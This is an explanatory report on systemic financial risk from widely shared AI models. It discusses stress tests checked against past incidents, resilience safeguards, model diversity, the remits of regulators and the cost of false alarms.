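In April 2026, supervisors and firms discussed how to test such systems at a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute organised with the FCA. More than 30 senior staff from institutions including the Bank of England, Barclays and HSBC took part. Naman Goel reports in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* that, in a poll, participants rated stress tests and adversarial tests as more informative about AI agents than benchmark scores. They thought the most underestimated risk was failures that become visible only in live, connected systems. Participants showed significant interest in testing for systemic risk, but the session on evaluation methods ran out of time to cover it in detail. They also expected financial institutions, regulators and academics to disagree most about how much evidence is enough.

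The workshop's panel discussed how a bank that rents a model may be able to test it only by sending inputs and reading the outputs. The bank then cannot tell whether a rival's model would fail on the same inputs, but a supervisor could compare all the banks' models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for evaluating whole populations of models in this way, as well as testing each one. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) similarly want auditors to examine how problems compound along the chain from a model to the people its decisions affect.

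Elsewhere, the work has mostly consisted of questions and scenarios. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at brokerages, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, published a report on AI and cyber attacks, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It covers common exposures and the shrinking time defenders have to react, and includes an illustrative scenario. To turn this scenario into a stress test, supervisors would have to add the firms' exposures, buffers and reactions and calculate the outcome.

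### Checking a test against real incidents

A supervisor can check a stress test by giving it only what was known at the start of a past incident and comparing its prediction with what happened. Two failures in New York show how much this check can reveal about the ten-bank model.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, damage in Lower Manhattan left some banks unable to send payments. Other banks received less than they expected and had trouble making their own payments, as James McAndrews and Simon Potter of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described in *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001*. This closely resembled the ten-bank example, in which cash collects at the banks that cannot send it and the others run short. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September alone.

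The ten-bank model would have predicted the wrong outcome for an earlier incident. In November 1985 a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to their buyers. The bank still had to pay for bonds as they arrived, but it could not collect money for those it could not deliver. It ran out of cash and had to borrow more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve, whereas in the model the bank with the faulty computer ends the day with extra cash. A supervisor who compared the two would learn that the model has to specify which transactions a fault stops and which continue.

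An incident that helped to build a test cannot also be used to check it. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) bases the size of its four AI scenarios on Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the US "flash crash" of 2010, the market turmoil of August 2024 and the CrowdStrike outage. This keeps the scenarios realistic, but reproducing those four events would prove little. To test the scenarios, the tester would need to set some other incidents aside from the beginning. Even then, an AI version of an old crisis remains a thought experiment. Kohli calculates that AI agents with 10 percent of the market would have deepened the crash of 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points, and no record can confirm or refute that figure.

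The incidents should include some that caused little damage. The 2023 attack on the US arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China is a good control, because a sound test should predict that the parent company's money would contain the $9 billion shortfall. If one incident in ten becomes systemic, a useless test that always predicts no crisis will still be right 90 percent of the time. With so few systemic cases, a tester learns more by not only checking whether a crisis followed but also comparing intermediate results, such as how many firms paid late, how much they had to borrow and how long they took to recover.

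Records of AI failures could be more useful for stress testing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that separates AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could. The OECD's *UK Regulators Warn of Cyber Risks from Frontier AI Models in Finance* (2026) classes the British authorities' warning of May 2026 as a hazard because no harm had occurred. Only incidents can show whether a predicted chain of events was right. Participants in the Turing workshop supported sharing information about incidents more systematically. The most useful records for a stress test would include how other firms reacted as well as what went wrong.

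A supervisor can test some theories without waiting for an AI crisis. Meng and Chen reason that if shared AI signals cause the danger, the returns of institutions that use AI should be about as similar in stressed periods as in calm ones. If debt causes it, those returns should spread out under stress, because some institutions are forced to sell sooner than others. In their data, the spread among AI users was only 8 percent wider in stressed periods, which could be chance, while among other institutions it was 41 percent wider. This favours the shared-signal explanation, but the data cover few crises and, because they are quarterly, cannot show what happened within a day. The paper's more detailed profiles of events such as the fall in Japanese shares in August 2024 come from its model, and Meng and Chen leave open whether they match actual trading.

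Planned drills can provide further evidence. Before a drill, the supervisor would write down how many payments the test predicts will be waiting after two hours, and the banks would then switch off the shared model on a quiet day. If the test predicts 10,000 and the banks have 60,000, either their fallbacks are weaker than they reported or the test has missed a dependency. The supervisor can correct the test and repeat the drill a few months later. A drill on a quiet day will not show whether healthy banks would hold back their payments in a crisis, so that assumption still has to be based on records such as those of September 2001.

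## Acting when the cascade cannot be forecast

Stress tests and drills cover only chains of events somebody has thought of. Some researchers and officials believe better data and models would reveal most cascades early enough to act. Others expect the next cascade to start somewhere unexpected, and would rather spend money on systems that can withstand many kinds of shock.

### The case for forecasting and the case for resilience

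One argument for forecasting is that somebody usually knew about the hazard before the disaster. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew well the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which are commonly believed to have been unforeseeable, but that organisational, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that Challenger's rubber seals could fail, for example, but the knowledge was scattered across many teams.

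If the information exists but is scattered, collecting it should help. The ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee took this position in December 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, by Stephen Cecchetti and three colleagues (not Meng and Chen's paper of the same title). Cecchetti and his colleagues want supervisors to monitor debts and connections across the whole financial system, with new arrangements for sharing data, and warn that a supervisor who relies on today's conventional tools will be "blind to emerging risks".

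The best-known argument on the other side comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow identified complexity and tight coupling as dangerous properties of a system. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand, and a university is complex but can cancel a lecture without stopping anything else. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

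Danielsson adds that financial crises tend to form where nobody is looking. The system is too large for anyone to watch all of it, and people who want to take hidden risks have good reason to move to the parts that supervisors watch least. Closer monitoring of banks, for example, can push risky lending into funds.

Neither argument is easy to test. Kroll and colleagues studied disasters, and after a disaster an inquiry can usually find someone who gave a warning. Perrow's theory implies that accidents will happen but does not specify how often, so a long period without one does not refute it. Kroll and colleagues do agree with Perrow that accidents can happen when every component works as intended.

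Resilience requires some forecasting too. A hospital that stores a week's supply of medicine assumes that a disruption will affect medicine and last no more than a week. But it does not need to know whether a strike, a flood or a software fault will cause the disruption. A bank can likewise prepare to lose its AI model for a day without predicting why the model will fail.

### What buffers achieved in March 2020

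After the crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators made banks hold more capital and more assets that they could quickly turn into cash. They designed these buffers for financial crises, but the next large shock was a pandemic, which tested whether buffers help against a shock that their designers did not foresee.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, reported in *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) that no internationally active bank had failed or needed significant public money between the start of the pandemic and July 2021. It found that the cost of insuring debt against default rose less for banks with more capital, and that these banks increased their lending more than others did.

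The evidence has two weaknesses. Governments supported borrowers who might otherwise have defaulted, and the Basel Committee could not separate the effect of this support from the effect of the buffers. Banks with little capital above the required level also tended to lend less, perhaps because they were afraid to use their buffers, and unused buffers do little for a bank's customers.

Markets outside the banks did much worse. Prime money market funds lend to companies and banks for short periods and let investors withdraw at short notice. In March 2020, investors withdrew $125 billion, or 11 percent of the funds' assets, according to BloombergQuint's *Shadow lenders poised to get tougher rules in global crackdown*. Investors also sold US government bonds, which they normally buy in a crisis. The sellers included funds that had borrowed to buy the bonds. The dealers who usually buy from such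 sellers could not or would not buy all the bonds on offer.

Central banks responded by buying assets and lending on a huge scale. The FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) concludes that without these measures the stress would very probably have worsened significantly. It also warns that they did not fix the weaknesses behind the turmoil, and that investors may take less care if they expect another rescue.

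The events of March 2020 therefore support both sides. The banks' buffers helped against a shock that nobody had specified in advance, but the reforms after 2008 had also helped move credit risk outside the banks, where there was less protection. That danger was partly known, since investors had already run from money market funds in September 2008.

AI users cannot count on the kind of rescue a central bank can provide by creating money within hours. No authority can create spare computing capacity or a sound replacement model that quickly, so users' protection has to be in place beforehand.

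### What each safeguard assumes and costs

**Spare capacity** helps if a service stops and its users can move to another supplier. If *f* out of *n* equal suppliers fail, each remaining supplier needs spare capacity equal to *f*/(*n* − *f*) of its normal load. Covering one failure takes 11 percent with ten suppliers but 50 percent with three. Concentrated markets therefore need the most idle capacity, and suppliers are always tempted to sell it. Spare capacity does not prevent wrong answers if the extra servers run the same faulty model.

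**Tested fallbacks** can also cover losses that have no technical cause. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026). By the end of the month, US policy was moving from a general block to controlled access, according to Techzine's *VS bepalen wie toegang krijgt tot krachtigste AI-modellen* (2026). A firm with a working substitute did not need to have predicted the order, but one whose substitute came from another American developer might have been exposed to the same kind of order. A second contract and staff practice cost money, and drills interrupt normal work. Fallbacks also depend on somebody noticing that the main model has failed.

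**Limiting how far one fault can reach** lets a firm cap its losses without estimating how likely the fault is. If a bank lets its AI agent send at most £2 million an hour and employees review the payments every three hours, a fault can misdirect no more than £6 million before the next review. But on a day when customers want to send £3 million an hour, a third of the money has to wait. The limit also protects only one bank. If eleven banks use the same agent with the same limit, they could lose £66 million in total.

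**Staged updates** would have greatly reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file, because the first computers to receive it crashed at once. Subtler faults are harder to catch. If a bank sends 1 percent of its 200,000 daily payments through a new model, and a flaw affects one payment in a thousand, there is an 86 percent chance that the flaw will appear on the first day. But if the flaw appears only when markets are under stress, a trial in a calm week will not trigger it.

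Delay is dangerous when the update fixes a security weakness. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a weakness before its finder makes it public. According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), advanced AI can now turn a weakness into a working attack in minutes or hours, where human experts needed days or weeks. If too many urgent updates arrive together, firms may have to either stay exposed or test less and risk an outage.

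**Automatic halts** stop an activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading after large price movements. They depend on a reliable signal and an activity that can wait. Cecchetti and colleagues think AI will make halts more important, but they cite evidence that prices become much more volatile near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. In January 2016, for example, China began closing its stock markets for the day if leading shares fell by 7 percent. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the limit was reached, and regulators then suspended the rule. Halting payments can be worse than halting trading, because missing payments caused the ten-bank system to fail.

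### When spreading users across models stops helping

A regulator could also require users to spread out across different models. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) examines this idea in a simulated farming region where each farm follows one model's fertilizer advice.

Each recommendation has an error that is particular to the farm and another that the model makes on every farm. Across 10,000 farms, the particular errors largely cancel out, but the shared ones do not. If a popular model recommends too much nitrogen, for instance, every farm that uses it may pollute the same river. The harm to the region grows with the square of the average error. If all the models are equally accurate and there are many farms, the total loss is proportional to

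1 + λs[(1 − κ)H + κ]

Here λ is the weight given to harm to the region, and s is the part of a model's squared error that all its users share. H measures concentration and is 1 if every farm uses the same model and 1/3 if three models have equal shares. κ (kappa) is the correlation between different models' shared errors.

Belgaid's main example sets λ at 20 and s at 0.25. A region with one model then has a loss of 6. Three equally accurate models with independent errors reduce the loss by 56 percent, to 2.67. But if their errors are perfectly correlated, the loss stays at 6 however the farms are divided among the models.

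Real models also differ in accuracy. Belgaid used test results for nine kinds of model and five Moroccan cereal crops, then looked for the best way to divide farms among the three most accurate models for each crop while keeping the average squared error within 10 percent of the best model's. For four of the five crops, this limit left at least 82 percent of farms with the best model.

| Correlation between models' shared errors | Reduction in loss: three equally accurate models with equal shares | Reduction in loss: five Moroccan crops with the accuracy limit |
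|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 percent | 11 to 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 28 percent | 1 to 16 percent |
| 0.95 | 3 percent | Almost none |

Dividing the farms equally among the three models also reduced the modelled loss when the models' errors were independent. But it raised the average squared error by 23 to 99 percent, far beyond the limit.

Belgaid's formula implies that, with two models, moving farms to the less accurate one cannot help once κ reaches a threshold, however much weight the regulator gives to regional harm. The threshold is the better model's typical error divided by the other's, or about 0.83 if the other's is 20 percent larger. The three forecasting models tested in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had an error correlation of 0.77, but that figure covers their whole error, while κ covers only the shared part.

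Belgaid assumed λ, s and κ instead of measuring them, so the percentages are not estimates of real harm avoided. Belgaid also measured accuracy against recommendations from Fertimap, a Moroccan fertilizer service, not actual harvests. If Fertimap gives bad advice, all nine kinds of model can learn to repeat it, and that advice would count as accurate. A regulator should therefore measure how the models' errors coincide and trace where their data come from before requiring diversity. A limit on market share alone could make advice less accurate without making the region safer.

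### Who could act

Most of these safeguards need somebody who has information about more than one firm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that nobody in the AI supply chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the task but may never hear about the weaknesses. Commercial secrecy keeps some risks hidden, and others arise only when several companies' products interact.

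A financial regulator can combine information from many banks, but its authority often doesn't extend to AI developers. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the EU's macroprudential authorities cannot regulate AI providers, because providers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. Hospitals and electricity companies have their own regulators, but a failed AI system in the power grid could also stop payments. No authority has a macroprudential mandate for AI across all these sectors.

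The ESRB has a macroprudential mandate for finance, but it can only warn and recommend. Between March and June 2026, it raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). Its formal warning, adopted on 25 June, asks authorities to take account of advanced AI in their supervision. The ECB, which supervises large banks directly, had asked those banks for plans by 31 October.

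Supervisors may soon be able to oversee AI developers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for critical suppliers. The officials gave no timetable and designated no new companies. Once a company is designated, its lead overseer can demand information, inspect it, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. These powers would help supervisors map dependencies, but Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the act aims to keep suppliers' services resilient and does not address systemic risks that the suppliers create.

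British financial firms also depend heavily on outside AI. It was present in 53 percent of the systems they consider highly important, according to a Bank of England and FCA survey described in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). UK Finance (2026), a trade body, reported that the Bank confirmed in July that it would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. Since January, British and EU authorities have had an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

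### What the ESRB's scientific committee recommended

Cecchetti and colleagues expect existing financial rules to be largely sufficient if authorities adjust them for AI's speed and scale. In a shorter version of *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, published in January 2026, they say the most pressing task is to adjust capital and liquidity requirements. For example, a bank whose depositors can leave within minutes may need more cash than current rules require. Central banks may also need to lend faster and to a wider range of institutions.

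They also recommend:

- reviewing the rules on automatic trading halts and insider trading
- labelling financial products to show when and how they use AI
- making AI providers bear some of the losses that their products cause
- requiring firms to show that they understand the AI they use
- giving supervisors more staff and computing power, and preferably AI systems of their own
- pooling resources across EU countries and cooperating with authorities outside the EU

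The proposal to make providers share losses depends on clear rules about who is liable when AI causes harm. If providers buy insurance, the risk may end up concentrated in a few insurers, so the committee wants authorities to watch for this.

The committee is confident in existing rules, but accepts that similar models, more cyber attacks and dependence on a few providers may require fundamental changes to them. These are among the main hazards of shared AI, so the exception covers much of the problem. The committee's assessment also extrapolates from conditions in autumn 2025. By June 2026 the ESRB was warning that simultaneous AI-powered attacks could permanently increase systemic cyber risk, and that no fully effective framework existed to reduce it.

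### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate warning system will mostly give false alarms if crises are rare. Suppose a crisis follows 1 percent of months, and the system gives a warning in 90 percent of those months and 10 percent of the others. Over 1,000 months, it gives 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so only one warning in twelve is right.

Such a warning can still be useful if the response is cheap. Acting is worthwhile when

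probability of a crisis > cost of acting / damage prevented

If asking banks to test their fallbacks costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage in a crisis, it is worthwhile when the probability of a crisis is above 1 percent. If suspending a shared model would prevent the same damage but costs £500 million, the probability has to be above 50 percent. A warning that is followed by a crisis one time in twelve, or about 8 percent of the time, therefore justifies the tests but not the suspension.

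False alarms cause other problems. People learn to ignore them, and a public warning about a weak bank can start the run it was meant to prevent. New rules can also come too early. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that early regulation would slow useful innovation and that late regulation might leave authorities unable to control the risk, so they recommend phasing rules in.

Permanent safeguards do not require predicting when a crisis will come, but someone has to pay for them every year, including years without a crisis. If a crisis comes once in 50 years on average and a safeguard would prevent £2 billion of damage, it is worth paying up to £40 million a year for it. This calculation still requires an estimate of how often crises happen.

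When nothing happens, it can be hard to tell a false alarm from a successful warning. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to fix software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. Supervisors can reduce this uncertainty by writing down what they expect to happen without a safeguard before firms adopt it. They can then compare outcomes at those firms with outcomes at similar firms that did not adopt it.

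### Signs that an assessment has stopped at the hazard

A reader can often tell from an assessment that its author identified the hazard but did not trace its systemic consequences. Common signs are:

- a severity score that does not say whether the system is calm or already under stress
- a fallback that nobody has traced to its supplier or tested with the main system switched off
- a count of a model's direct customers that leaves out those who use it through another company's product
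- an error rate for each model but no count of the cases that several models got wrong together
- a scenario that ends with the first firm's customers
- a forecast in which nobody sells, withdraws money, changes supplier or switches the model off
- an estimate for a large failure that simply multiplies the damage from a small one
- a recommendation to "monitor the risk" that does not say who will act, at what point, or with what authority
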